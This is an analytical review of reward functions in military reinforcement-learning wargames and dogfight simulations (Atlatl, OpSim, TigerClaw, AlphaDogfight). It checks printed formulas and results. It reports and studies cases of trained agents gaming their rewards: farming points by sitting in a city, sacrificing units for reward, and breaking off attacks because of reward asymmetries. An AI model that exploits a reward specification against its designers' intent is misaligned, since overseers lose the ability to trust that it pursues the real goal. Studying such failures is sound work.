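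When three Blue units attacked two Red ones, the agents sometimes mistimed the assault on the stronger Red unit. By the strengths given in the thesis, this cost Blue another 50 points of strength and 100 points of score. It cost no reward, because all three units survived. Five agents trained from varied starting positions averaged within 2 points of the maximum reward of 175, while their average scores ranged from −10.5 to 7.8. (The thesis's table of these results has the labels for score and reward swapped.)

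Another Blue agent learned to sacrifice a unit. When a Red unit blocked the passage to a city, Blue's first unit attacked until Red destroyed it, and the second then destroyed the weakened Red unit and took the city. The game score subtracts 200 points for losing the first unit and adds 100 for destroying the Red one. The training reward subtracts nothing when the Blue unit is lost, but it halves Blue's rewards from then on.

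A later dissertation on Atlatl, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), compares agents trained on two rewards. One is based mainly on the game score but is also meant to limit losses. The other leaves out the score and encourages units to stay close together near cities and to mass on a single enemy when they outnumber it.

### OpSim: when distance costs more than a lost unit

The Army Research Laboratory's OpSim agent also traded units at one for one. Goecks and colleagues give these reward values:

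- an enemy unit destroyed: +1
- a friendly unit destroyed: −1
- an enemy unit damaged: +0.5
- a friendly unit damaged: −0.5
- distance from the goal: −0.01 per kilometer at every step

If the first four values apply once per event, a unit that stays one kilometer from its goal for 100 steps, or 10 kilometers away for 10 steps, loses as many points as a destroyed unit. How much this matters depends on the number of steps in a battle. Park and colleagues, who used a later version of the same scenario, equate 30,000 battles with 9 million steps, or 300 steps per battle. The 2021 version may have differed, so the step counts in this table are assumptions.

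| Assumed steps away from the goal | Points lost by one unit at 2 km | Points lost by one unit at 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 300 | 6 | 30 |

In the later version, each side had 13 units. Destroying all of Red would earn Blue 13 points, or 19.5 if it also earned the damage points for each unit. Over 300 steps, the penalty for a single Blue unit that stayed 10 kilometers from its goal would cancel all of those points.

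Under this reading, waiting can lower the reward more than losing units does. If four Blue units wait 5 kilometers from their goals for 60 steps while artillery weakens the defenders, the delay subtracts 4 × 5 × 60 × 0.01 = 12 points. An immediate attack that lost three units and otherwise gave the same result would subtract only 3. The formula doesn't specify whether the distance penalty stops when a unit is destroyed. If it does stop, the incentive would be even worse, because a unit stuck 10 kilometers from its goal with 200 steps left would lose 1 point by being destroyed and save 20.

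The trained agent did not behave this way. Goecks and colleagues compared it over 100 battles with a rule-based commander that military experts had written from doctrine. Average Blue casualties were about 4 units with the commander and 0.4 with the agent. Average Red casualties were 5.4 and 8.4, so Red's losses per Blue loss were about 1.4 with the commander and 21 with the agent. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the same project, gives almost the same result, with Blue losses of 0.5.

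The agent achieved this by fighting only with its most lethal units, the companies equipped with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable units out of contact. The reward helps explain this choice. Losing a mortar unit carried the same penalty as losing a tank company, so the agent scored higher by fighting with whichever units destroyed the most enemies for each loss it risked. This was also sensible tactics in this scenario, but in another, the same reward would let the agent lose a tank company to destroy a mortar unit with no net change in its score.

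### Checking the reported reward of 195

Goecks and colleagues report a mean reward of 195 for Blue and −317 for Red at the point in training from which they took the tested agent. The printed values cannot produce 195 if each event counts once. The 8.4 Red units destroyed in the test battles would earn Blue 8.4 points, or 12.6 with the points for damage. If Red had 13 units, damage to the survivors could add 2.3, for a total of about 15 points at most before any deductions for Blue's losses and distance. Destroying all 13 would earn Blue only a tenth of the reported figure.

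If both sides use the same formula, every point Blue gains from combat is a point Red loses, so adding the two rewards cancels the combat terms and leaves only the distance penalties. The sum is 195 − 317 = −122, and the figures Narayanan and colleagues report for their run, 200 and −322, have the same sum. At 0.01 per kilometer, a total penalty of 122 corresponds to 26 units averaging about 1.6 kilometers from their goals over 300 steps. That distance is low for an attack across a wide area, but not impossible.

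So the distance term may work as printed, while the combat terms add more to the total than their printed values suggest. The simulator may add them at every step for as long as a unit remains damaged or destroyed. If Blue were ahead by 8 destroyed units, it would then receive 8 points per step and could reach the reported total within 24 to 40 steps. The software might also multiply the rewards by a constant or add up the same reward for many units. However, Narayanan and colleagues mention a "no goal reward" update before their final run. If that means they removed the distance term, the missing 122 points need another explanation.

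What the agent was trained to do depends on whether a destroyed unit subtracts 1 point once or at every step. If it subtracts the point once, the penalty for delay soon exceeds the penalty for losses. If it subtracts a point at every step, one destroyed unit counts as much as ten units standing 10 kilometers from their goals, so the agent should protect its force and destroy Red early. The low casualties fit the second reading better but don't prove it, since strong tanks could have produced a fast advance with few losses under either. A log of the rewards from a single battle would settle the question.

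### When a sacrifice is acceptable

Goecks and colleagues warn that learned policies will sacrifice units if this leads to a higher reward at the end, and that a human commander might not accept such a decision. They therefore penalized losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. The Atlatl agent that sacrificed a unit to open a passage is closer to what they describe than their own OpSim agent, whose casualties are not an example of the problem.

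But commanders also accept losses for a purpose. A rear guard may keep fighting a battle it cannot win so that the main force can escape, and a force may lose several platoons in an assault across a river. If the reward values units and objectives as the commander would, an agent that gives up a platoon for a crossing is doing what the commander wants. The sacrifice alone is therefore not evidence of a fault.

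But the value a commander places on a kill or a loss changes with the situation, while these rewards fix it in advance and count nothing after the battle ends. A tank company that survives can fight the next day, and none of the rewards above gives Blue anything for that. In TigerClaw, the brigade attacks so that the division behind it can continue east, and the brigade's condition afterward is part of the plan. A designer could add points for the strength that remains at the end, so that losses late in the battle would also lower the reward.

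A practical way to test whether a loss is an artifact of the reward is to compare what losing the unit achieved with how heavily the formula penalized it. The loss in Atlatl's blocked passage is arguable, because it opened the way to a city. When a unit walks into enemy fire on the last turn, when the reward has no penalty for losses, it achieves nothing, and the behavior is plainly an artifact.

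The laboratory's later OpSim work suggests that valuing a kill and a loss equally need not lead to heavy losses. Park and colleagues kept the rewards for Red losses and the penalties for Blue losses and distance, but scaled each component to lie between −2 and 2. They added a penalty for units that moved without an assigned goal. In ten test battles, the agent destroyed all of Red while most Blue units remained fully capable. They also changed what the agent could observe, so the new reward may not fully explain the result.

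### Setting penalties by outcome

A designer can also decide which outcomes must never produce a net gain in points and set the penalties accordingly. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated dogfights between small teams in a Swiss study, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A kill earns between 1 and 2 points. An aircraft loses 2 points if an opponent shoots it down, 2 if it destroys a friendly aircraft, and 5 if it leaves the permitted area. They set the last penalty at 5 so that an aircraft would end with a negative total if it scored two kills and then left the area.

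The printed values meet that aim but leave another trade open:

- One kill, then shot down: −1 to 0
- Two kills, then shot down: 0 to +2
- Two kills, then out of the area: −3 to −1

The penalty for losing an aircraft is between one and two times the reward for a kill, depending on the value of the kill. Trading one aircraft for another therefore never yields a positive net reward, but destroying two opponents before being lost usually does. Selmonaj and colleagues intended part of the kill reward to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but as printed, that part grows with the share of ammunition the aircraft has used.

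A negative total matters only when an aircraft can't get the kills without leaving, for example when it has to chase its targets over the boundary. If it already has two kills, it keeps those points whether it stays or leaves, and leaving still loses it 5 points. Discounting can also make the total positive. The study used γ = 0.95, so a 5-point penalty that arrives five steps (typically half a second in the simulator) after two kills worth 2 points each counts as only 3.9 points against their 4.

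Selmonaj and colleagues also trained a commander program that tells each aircraft whether to attack or escape. Its reward includes 1 point for a kill, −1 for a loss and −2 for leaving the area. The commander's exchange rate is therefore 1, which is more permissive than the rate for most kills by the aircraft it commands.

Their experiments with escape behavior show the same kind of imbalance as OpSim's distance term. The basic escape reward contained only penalties. In one variant, an aircraft also gained 0.1 points for every step it spent more than 13 kilometers from its opponents, so 20 of these steps, in an episode of up to 300, offset the 2-point penalty for being shot down. Agents trained with the extra points survived for less time than those trained on penalties alone.

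Selmonaj and colleagues explain that the accumulated points could keep the total positive even after a loss. This explanation is incomplete, because an aircraft that is shot down also loses the chance to earn more distance points. The explanation for a second variant, which also required high speed, is more direct. Its faster aircraft left the permitted area more often.

The study also tested a larger penalty for friendly kills. The basic reward took 2 points from an aircraft that shot down a teammate, and the stricter version took 2 points from the victim as well. Under the stricter version, friendly kills fell, but so did kills of opponents, and more battles ended in a draw. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the basic reward because it performed better in combat. An air force would probably give friendly kills more weight than a win rate does.

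## Paying for ground taken or held

Points for kills and losses give an agent no reason to be in one place rather than another, but most orders name a place, such as a town to hold or a river to cross. A designer can give a single reward when a unit arrives there, or a holding reward at the end of every turn the unit spends there.

### One payment or one every turn

Suppose that destroying the only Red unit earns 100 points, and that fighting it delays Blue's arrival at a city by three turns. If reaching the city earns a single reward of P points, going straight there earns P and fighting first earns 100 + P, so fighting first is better however large P is. Discounting gives the agent only a slight reason to hurry. With γ = 0.99 per turn, a three-turn delay reduces the value of P by about 3 percent, so P would have to be more than 30 times the reward for destroying Red before the agent did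 better by skipping the fight.

With a holding reward of v points per turn, the same delay loses the agent 3v points. The agent therefore earns more by leaving Red alone when v exceeds 33.3, a third of the reward for destroying Red. The holding total also grows for as long as the unit stays, until the battle ends, which makes objective farming possible. OpSim's distance penalty accumulates in the same way, but as a negative reward.

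The weakness of a one-time reward is that a unit can enter the city, collect the points and leave. Unless the software limits the reward to once per battle, the agent can also collect it repeatedly by going back and forth. The designer can prevent this by switching the reward off after the first arrival or by deducting the same amount when the unit leaves.

### A city worth 0, 20 or 60 points

Cannon and Goericke tested a reward for holding ground in Atlatl. Two Blue units faced one stationary Red unit in 20-turn battles on a map with a city hexagon in the southwest. Blue received the city's value at the end of each turn in which one of its units occupied the city. The training reward again used the multiplier for surviving Blue units. They trained five agents for 2 million steps at each of three city values.

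If Blue bypassed Red, it could reach the city on turn 11 and hold it for ten turns. If both units attacked first, the arrival time depended on Red's random choice of target:

- Red hits the right-hand unit: both Blue units must stay to destroy Red. The left-hand unit then reaches the city on turn 15 and holds it for six turns.
- Red hits the left-hand unit: that unit leaves for the city at once, arrives on turn 13 and holds it for eight turns. The other unit, still at full strength, destroys Red alone.

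Both Blue units survive in each case, so the multiplier stays at 1. Fighting first earns 100 + 6v or 100 + 8v, for an average of 100 + 7v, and going straight to the city earns 10v. The table compares these calculated rewards with what the trained agents earned.

| City value per turn | Straight to the city | Fight first (average) | What the agents did | Average reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
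| 0 | 0 | 100 | All five destroyed Red and stopped | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 240 | Three fought, then occupied the city | 239–244 | 114–115 |
| 20 | 200 | 240 | Two reportedly ignored Red | 180 | 80 |
| 60 | 600 | 520 | All five bypassed Red and sat in the city | 600 | 600 |

The thesis has several slips here. It sometimes gives the highest city value as 40, but only 60 fits the reported reward of 600 for ten turns. In the results for a city worth 20 points, it swaps the labels for score and reward and lists the two best rewards, 220 and 260, in the wrong order. For the highest city value, it gives the best reward for fighting first as 340, "160 points less" than the optimum. A reward of 340 would be right for a city worth 40 points and an arrival on turn 15. At 60 points, fighting first earns 460 or 580, an average of 80 less than going straight to the city.

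The break-even value comes from setting the two plans equal:

10v = 100 + 7v, so v = 33.3

In general, the break-even value is the reward for destroying Red divided by the number of turns in the city lost to the fight. The tested values of 20 and 60 are well below and well above it. At 40 points, the two plans would have differed by only 20 points, so the slip in the thesis matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

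All the agents at 0 and 60 points found the better plan, usually within the first few hundred thousand steps. At 20 points, the three successful agents found theirs before step 200,000. Cannon and Goericke explain that the algorithm tries fewer new actions as training goes on, so the other two agents settled on a worse plan before finding a better one.

It is less certain what that worse plan was. According to the thesis, the two agents ignored Red completely and went straight to the city. But a direct run like the one at 60 points would have earned a reward of 200 and a score of 200, and these agents had a reward of 180 and a score of 80. They could have spent nine turns in the city and taken one hit from Red, which lowers the score by 100. They would have got the same figures by destroying Red, which leaves the score at 0, and then holding the city for only four turns. For one of the two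 agents, the training log supports the second explanation. After 100,000 steps, its average reward was 99 and its average score was −4, almost exactly what an agent gets by destroying Red and ignoring the city. Those averages later rose to 180 and 80, so that agent may have been slow to reach the city after the fight.

The clear case of farming is therefore at 60 points, where the agents learned their reward perfectly. At that value, two turns in the city earn more than destroying a Red unit, which represents a regiment in Atlatl.

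Under the game score, however, going straight to the city beats fighting first at every positive city value, because Blue's losses count double. If the city is worth v points per turn, fighting first averages 7v − 25 points, compared with 10v for going straight there. At 20 points per turn, the three agents that the thesis counts as successful averaged about 115, although they could have scored 200 by never attacking. Even if both sides' losses counted equally, fighting first would improve the score only when the city was worth less than 12.5 points per turn.

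### Moving the city

In a follow-up, Cannon and Goericke fixed the city's value at 24 points and moved the city between five places. Five new agents trained for 3 million steps each, switching to the next map after every battle, and received an extra input marking the city's position. Each agent then fought 100 test battles on each map, and on any given map it followed the best plan in either all 100 or none.

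| Map | Best plan under the training reward | Best reward | Agents that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destroy Red, which starts in the city, then occupy it | 212.8, 388 or 436 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | Attack Red with both units, then occupy the city | 436 or 484 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | Occupy the city and leave Red alone | 480 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | Destroy Red with both units, then occupy the city | 340 | 5 of 5 |
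| 5 | Attack Red with both units, then occupy the city | 436 or 484 | 1 of 5 |

On Map 3, staying still was the best plan by both the reward and the game score. One Blue unit could hold the city for all 20 turns and earn 20 × 24 = 480 points. Leaving the city to fight would have been worthwhile only if Blue lost no more than four turns of holding it. The other Blue unit had nothing to gain by attacking alone, because Red would fire first and win, and losing that unit would halve Blue's later points for the city.

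Map 5 looks similar, but the numbers are different. Four agents went straight to the city and held it for 16 turns, earning 384 points. Attacking Red first would have shortened their time in the city either not at all or by two turns, depending on which unit Red hit. They would have earned 484 or 436 points, an average of 76 more. Because the delay is so short, skipping the fight would have earned more on average only if the city were worth over 100 points per turn.

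The rewards on Maps 2 and 5 are identical, yet all five agents found the best plan on Map 2 and only one found it on Map 5, so the difference must come from the training. More or better training should therefore stop the farming on Map 5. At 60 points in the first experiment, however, more training would only make farming more certain, and the designer would have to change the reward to stop it.

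The game score again makes the agents harder to judge. If the four failed agents stayed out of Red's range on Map 5, they scored 384, more than the 336 or 334 that the supposedly better plan scores.

On Map 1, the game score fell by 24 points per turn while Red held the city, for seven or eight turns. The training reward left out those drops, as it did losses. Blue therefore had an incentive to take the city but no penalty for leaving it in Red's hands, so an agent that could not take the city would have no reason to drive Red out.

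### TigerClaw's river crossing

In the Army Research Laboratory's StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, the agent gains 10 points for crossing the wadi and loses 10 for going back. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, the 2024 study that reused the scenario, specifies that the agent earns the crossing points for each unit.

Because a unit loses as many points for retreating as it gains for crossing, it gains nothing by going back and forth. Without discounting, a unit that crosses, retreats and crosses again receives 10 − 10 + 10 = 10 points, the same as for crossing once. With discounting, each later term is smaller than the one before, so the total never exceeds the first 10 points. A unit can do no better than to cross as early as possible and stay across.

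This resembles a potential-based bonus with a potential of 10 on the east bank and zero on the west, except that the points remain for every unit that finishes the battle on the east bank. The term therefore changes which policy is best, as intended. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, it should encourage Blue to cross and start the fight.

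The protection depends on the deduction, which the laboratory's first report describes inconsistently. Narayanan and colleagues include the 10-point deduction for going back in their description of the reward function, but their table of rewards and their account of the training list only the points for crossing. They say the points come from a trigger in the game's map editor, which can fire when a unit enters a marked region. If the agent trained without the deduction and the trigger fired on every entry, ten crossings by one platoon would earn as much as destroying ten Red platoons. None of the laboratory's accounts mentions such shuttling, and the later papers include the deduction, but a reader who wants to rule out farming would need to check the trigger in the map file. The trigger may also have rewarded crossings at the wrong place, since early agents found a way to drive armor over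 terrain meant to be impassable.

The points for crossing also cancel the penalty for losing a platoon that crosses. A platoon that crosses and is then destroyed earns 10 − 10 = 0, the same as a platoon that never moves. If it destroys one Red platoon first, it earns 10. The equal weights for kills and losses suggest that one loss cancels one kill, which is true once the platoon is across, but not when the agent is deciding whether to send it. To reward ground that Blue still holds, the designer could also take back the crossing points when a unit is lost on the east bank, so that losing it there would subtract 20 points.

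Narayanan and colleagues state that the order behind the scenario requires the task force to seize Objective Lion as well as make the crossing. *COA-GPT* (2024), which uses language models to draft plans for the same scenario, also gives seizing the objective as the task. The published reward includes nothing for it. Destroying Red probably brings Blue close to the objective, because Red's script makes it defend the places Blue wants. But an agent that crossed, destroyed Red and stopped short of Objective Lion would lose no points.

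### The comparison with a human player

Goecks and colleagues trained the TigerClaw agent in 8,000 simulated battles against a rule-based StarCraft II opponent and tested it in 100 more. For comparison, a human played ten battles against the same opponent, and an agent that chose actions at random served as a lower baseline. The trained agent earned slightly more reward than the human and lost fewer Blue units, but neither measure shows whether Blue took Objective Lion.

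The amount of training is unclear. The paper equates 8 million training steps with 12,800 battles, so 8,000 battles would be 5 million steps. But it reports that the agents needed more than 40 million steps, or 64,000 battles, to perform satisfactorily.

A later experiment from the same laboratory makes the result look less secure. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare et al., 2022) used the same reward and trained agents for about 112,000 battles. Some agents trained in the ordinary way, starting each battle from the beginning. Others followed a curriculum based on one recorded human battle. They first practiced only its closing stage, and their starting point moved back toward the beginning as they matched the human's score. For each method, one version of the agent received an image of the map and another received only a list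 of numbers about the units.

The last column of this table applies the 10-point values to the reported casualties and leaves out any points for crossing.

| Player | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed | Points from kills and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
| Curriculum, with image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Curriculum, numbers only | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24 |
| Ordinary training, with image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |
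| Ordinary training, numbers only | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11 |

The ordinary agents lost four to five times as many units as the human and destroyed fewer. This doesn't directly contradict the 2021 result, because the agents' inputs and available orders had changed and the human benchmark was a single demonstration. But it shows that the reward alone was not enough to produce a human-level commander, even after many more battles than the 8,000 reported in 2021. Waytowich and colleagues conclude that their best curriculum agent matched the human expert. It matched the expert in Blue losses but destroyed about four fewer Red units.

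The points for crossing may have hidden how badly the ordinary agents fought. *COA-GPT* lists 16 Blue units. If the 2022 force was the same and every unit crossed, Blue earned 160 points for ground, while the ordinary agent with the image earned only 15 from the fighting. Its total of 175 would suggest a clear success, even though it lost about 85 percent of its force. A study that rewards agents for taking or holding ground should therefore report those points separately from the points for combat.

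These losses were avoidable under this reward, since the best curriculum agent trained on the same values and lost fewer than three units. As on Map 5 in Atlatl, a better plan was available, but the ordinary agents did not find it.

### Removing the payment for ground

The 2024 study removed the reward points for terrain from its second map to see whether Blue would defend. The map represents the Army's National Training Center in California. Blue started in defense of Fort Irwin, and Red followed a script to seek out and destroy Blue.

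The trained agent attacked instead. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* describes its strategy as aggressively pursuing and eliminating the Red units. This is unsurprising because kills still earned points, even though advancing no longer did, and holding Fort Irwin earned none. Blue lost nothing by leaving the base, or even by letting Red enter it. Pursuit could also earn the points for kills sooner, making them worth more if the agent discounts later rewards.

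A designer who wants an agent to defend a place has to include that place in the reward. One way is to reverse the crossing term, deducting points when a Red unit enters Fort Irwin and returning them when Blue drives it out. Blue would then gain no net points from Red repeatedly entering and leaving. Rewarding Blue for every turn it stays at the base would also keep it there, but if that reward were high enough, Blue would stay even when a short counterattack could end the threat.

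Pursuing the attackers may still have protected Fort Irwin, since any that were destroyed could not reach it. The agent disobeyed if its order was to remain in position, but may not have if the order was to keep the enemy out.

### When sitting on an objective is right

An agent that stays in one place is not necessarily farming. A unit with orders to hold a bridge until relief arrives should stay there, even if it could earn points by chasing a weak enemy nearby. In Atlatl, the city's value is meant to represent its importance. A commander who would rather hold the city two turns longer than destroy a Red regiment should accept the agents' behavior at 60 points. For a commander who considers Red the main threat, the same behavior is an error, and the break-even value shows how far the designer must lower the reward to correct it.

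The thesis does not specify what the city is for, so its results cannot show which commander is right. The problem was also easier than it would be in a real operation because the Red unit never left its position, so Blue could bypass it without risking a counterattack. The agents learned to occupy a city that nobody would try to retake, which is much simpler than holding one.

In another scenario, Cannon and Goericke trained Blue against a Red unit that wandered at random, then used the trained Blue as the opponent for new Red agents. One of these learned to meet Blue at the city and attack it there. Blue had two units against one and the protection of the city, but it usually failed to return fire, and Red usually won. Points for occupying the city had taught Blue to go there but not to defend it. Cannon and Goericke attribute Blue's failure to its lack of experience with an opponent that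 behaved like this Red agent.

A reader can test for farming by changing the reward for holding ground and retraining the agents. In the first city experiment, agents should fight at 25 points per turn and bypass Red at 45. If they sit in the city at both values, the reward is probably not the cause. A hand-written plan can then show whether the agents could have earned a higher return, as they could on Map 5. If the agents change their behavior near the break-even value, the designer has to decide how much the city is worth.

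Changing how the reward is given can also bring it closer to the order. If the order is to possess the city when the battle ends, a single reward at the end expresses this directly, though it is sparse. If early possession matters, a reward for holding the city, capped at a maximum total, still gives Blue some reason to hurry and removes the incentive to stay once Blue reaches the cap. The Army Research Laboratory has continued to work on this problem. Su (2022), in *ARL Battlespace*, describes shaping rewards for bridgehead and river-crossing scenarios around the plans of human commanders.

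## Rewarding position in a dogfight

Many air-combat designers reward an agent at every step for its position relative to its opponent. A fighter's gun fires forward, so a pilot wants to be close behind the other aircraft with the nose pointed at it, where the enemy cannot shoot back. This position moves with the enemy, so it cannot be a fixed point on the map, like a city that a ground unit can earn points for reaching.

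Dogfight studies rewarded position mainly because gun hits are too rare to learn from. In the simulator for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent scored a hit only when its nose pointed within 1 degree of an opponent 500 to 3,000 feet away. That cone covers about 1/13,000 of all possible directions, so an untrained agent pointing at random would almost never score, even at the right distance.

Two angles describe the agent's position relative to its opponent. The track angle is the angle between the agent's nose and the line to its opponent, so it is 0 degrees when the agent points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle is the angle between the opponent's tail and the line from the opponent to the agent. It is 0 degrees when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when directly in front.

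### The rules of the AlphaDogfight Trials

The trials ended on August 20, 2020, after three days of simulated fights. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, lists eight teams: Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Each agent flew a simulated F-16 against a single opponent. Its only weapon was a gun, and it had exact data on the position and motion of both aircraft.

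*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Lockheed Martin's account, gives the damage formula. While the opponent was inside the cone, it lost health at a rate that depended only on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The gun's damage rate was 1 per second at 500 feet, 0.6 at 1,500 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. The gun did no damage at distances under 500 feet. If an aircraft started with a health of 1, as the formula suggests, an opponent that kept its aim steady from 1,500 feet destroyed it in about 1.7 seconds. Damage did not depend on chance, unlike in the missile fights of Toubman and colleagues.

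An aircraft lost the fight if its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, a floor pilots call the hard deck. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The simulator's own reward counted the damage an agent inflicted but not the damage it took.

Agents lost many early fights by hitting the floor. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, quotes Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, as saying the company's agents once hit the floor in almost half of all defensive situations.

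### Lockheed Martin's reward terms

Lockheed Martin's team replaced the simulator's reward with a sum of terms that the agent received at every step, 50 times per simulated second. The table lists each term's value as the paper's text describes it. "Control zone" and the two "shooters" are separately trained policies.

| Term | Points per step | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | +1 directly behind the opponent with the nose on it; −1 in front of the opponent | Control zone |
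| Track angle | 0 with the nose on the opponent; −1 with the nose pointing directly away | Both shooters, selector |
| Closure | Positive for approaching from behind; smaller at short distances | Control zone |
| Hitting | About +3 (control zone, conservative shooter); up to about +4 (aggressive shooter); +5 (selector) | All |
| Being hit | About −3, up to −4 and −5 for the same policies | All |
| Low altitude | −2 at 1,300 feet; almost −4 at 1,000 feet | All |
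| Too close | Up to −2 for coming within about 800 feet from behind | Control zone |

The control-zone policy tries to reach a position behind the opponent from which the opponent cannot dislodge it. Fighter pilots helped design its reward. The two shooters concentrate on hitting the opponent. The aggressive shooter's reward for hitting and penalty for being hit both grow as the distance shrinks, while the conservative shooter's both stay at 3 points over most of the gun's range.

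A fourth trained policy, the selector, decides ten times per second which of the other three flies the aircraft. The largest terms in its reward are for hitting and being hit, and they follow the simulator's damage score more closely than the position terms do. The team added a smaller track-angle penalty to help the selector learn, and the altitude penalty to stop it from switching between policies in ways that flew the aircraft into the floor.

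The shooters' track-angle term is unusually strict about small errors. Its formula is

−(track angle / 180)^(4/9)

The shooter loses 0.10 points per step when it is 1 degree off target. A penalty proportional to the angle, like the selector's, would deduct less than 0.01. The power of 4/9 therefore gives the shooter a strong incentive to correct its last degree of error, which it needs to do because the damage cone is narrow.

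### A tail chase and a head-on pass

The choice of position term has its clearest effect when two aircraft fly straight at each other. Suppose they are a mile apart, too far to shoot. The table uses the printed formulas to compare this position with three others.

| Position | Track angle | Adverse angle | Control zone: relative position | Shooters: track angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase, nose on target | 0° | 0° | +1 | 0 |
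| Head-on, nose on target | 0° | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind, chasing | 180° | 180° | −1 | −1 |
| Flying directly away from each other | 180° | 0° | 0 | −1 |

The control-zone policy loses as much in a head-on approach as with an enemy on its tail. It can earn 2 points more per step by getting behind the opponent. A shooter gains nothing from this until it can fire, because a head-on approach already earns the highest value of its track-angle term. If the shooter has to turn its nose 10 degrees away to get behind the opponent, it loses 0.28 points at every step of the turn.

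Once the aircraft are nose to nose and in range, each can hit the other. At 1,500 feet, the aggressive shooter gains 3.47 points per step for hitting and loses 3.40 for being hit, a net gain of 0.07. If it turns 90 degrees away and the opponent keeps its aim, it loses 3.40 points per step for being hit and another 0.73 for its track angle. Staying nose to nose therefore scores much better than turning away, unless the shooter can dodge.

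A tail chase at the same distance would earn the full 3.47 points, so the shooter still does better behind its opponent if it gets there. But its reward gives it little reason to spend time getting there first. This fits the team's report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The team attributes this to the reward not depending on the adverse angle. That explanation is nearly right, but the penalty for being hit does depend on this angle when the opponent's nose points within about 2 degrees of the agent.

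### Two formulas with the wrong sign

The paper describes the term for being hit as a penalty, but its printed formula puts a minus sign in front of a factor that is already negative. The signs cancel, so the agent gains points when the opponent hits it. Anyone who copies the printed equations into a program will therefore train a different agent from the paper's. Under those equations, the aggressive shooter would earn 3.47 + 3.40 = 6.87 points per step in the head-on pass at 1,500 feet, about twice as much as in a tail chase.

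As printed, the second minus sign would reward the agent for being hit. Such a reward would also produce head-on attacks, so those attacks alone cannot rule it out. But the team describes the conservative shooter as avoiding the enemy's aim at every distance, which would make little sense under that reward. The sign is therefore probably a mistake in the paper rather than in the software.

The too-close term has a similar problem. As printed, it deducts almost 2 points when the agent is behind its opponent at any distance well above 800 feet and almost nothing when the agent is much closer, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Even in its intended form, the term applies only when the agent is behind its opponent, and no other term penalizes a near collision in a head-on pass.

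### Why the agent broke off too early

Lockheed Martin's agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, partly with shots from the front and side. It lost the final to Heron Systems' agent. In most of the final's fights, Lockheed's agent was shot down in the first head-on exchange, and Heron's agent survived with little health left.

According to Lockheed Martin, its agent scored 7 percent more hits than Heron's but from farther away, so each hit did less damage. Inside 800 feet it seemed to stop attacking and seek a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. The team suspects that a training shortcut caused this behavior. The team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten because fights often ended moments after the first hit, which gave the agent few examples to learn from. The agent also had no information about how much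 health the opponent had left.

The printed reward suggests a more direct cause. The reward for hitting fades out below about 1,000 feet, but the penalty for being hit does not. The table shows both terms for the aggressive shooter in a head-on pass, using the intended form of the penalty.

| Distance in feet | Damage per second to each aircraft | Points for hitting | Points for being hit | Net |
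|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | +2.42 | −2.86 | −0.44 |
| 1,500 | 0.60 | +3.47 | −3.40 | +0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | +2.00 | −3.68 | −1.68 |
| 800 | 0.88 | +0.04 | −3.78 | −3.75 |

At 800 feet, a shooter that turns 20 degrees away loses 0.38 points for its track angle but avoids losing 3.78 if the turn takes it out of the enemy's aim. This reward therefore teaches the agent to break off, and the other policies and the selector have the same gap. In the simulator, however, damage is greatest at short distances. If two aircraft approach at a steady speed, an agent that stops shooting at 800 feet gives up 23 percent of the damage it could have inflicted between 3,000 and 500 feet. That could have decided the result in fights that Heron won by a small margin.

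Heron's developers had a different explanation. Bell told Aviation Week that Lockheed Martin's agent kept losing its aim for fractions of a second. Heron's agent adjusted its controls about 10 times per second instead of 50, which made its flight smoother. Bell's explanation is hard to reconcile with Lockheed Martin's count of hits, unless the two companies counted differently. Researchers could tell from a log of the distance and damage at each step whether aim or distance mattered more.

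The reward also gives no points for winning. A shooter earns points while it keeps hitting the opponent and stops earning them when the opponent is destroyed. With the conservative shooter's 3 points per step and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a kill from behind at 1,500 feet takes 83 steps and earns about 170 points after discounting. At 2,500 feet, it takes 250 steps and earns about 276. The slower kill earns more, although it gives the opponent three times as long to escape.

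With ten times the health, both attacks last so long that discounting makes their returns practically equal, at 300 points. The conservative shooter then has no reason to close in and finish the fight. This supports the team's suspicion about the added health, but the missing reward for victory is also part of the problem, because a single bonus for destroying the opponent would have given the agent a reason to finish.

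### What Heron disclosed about its reward

Heron's agent, Falco, later beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0. The company described Falco's reward only in outline. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron vice president Brett Darcey called it a very simple scheme based on the track angle and the distance to the target, with "some other things built off of that". Darcey gave no formula or weights, so readers can't use this description to calculate Falco's reward for a head-on pass.

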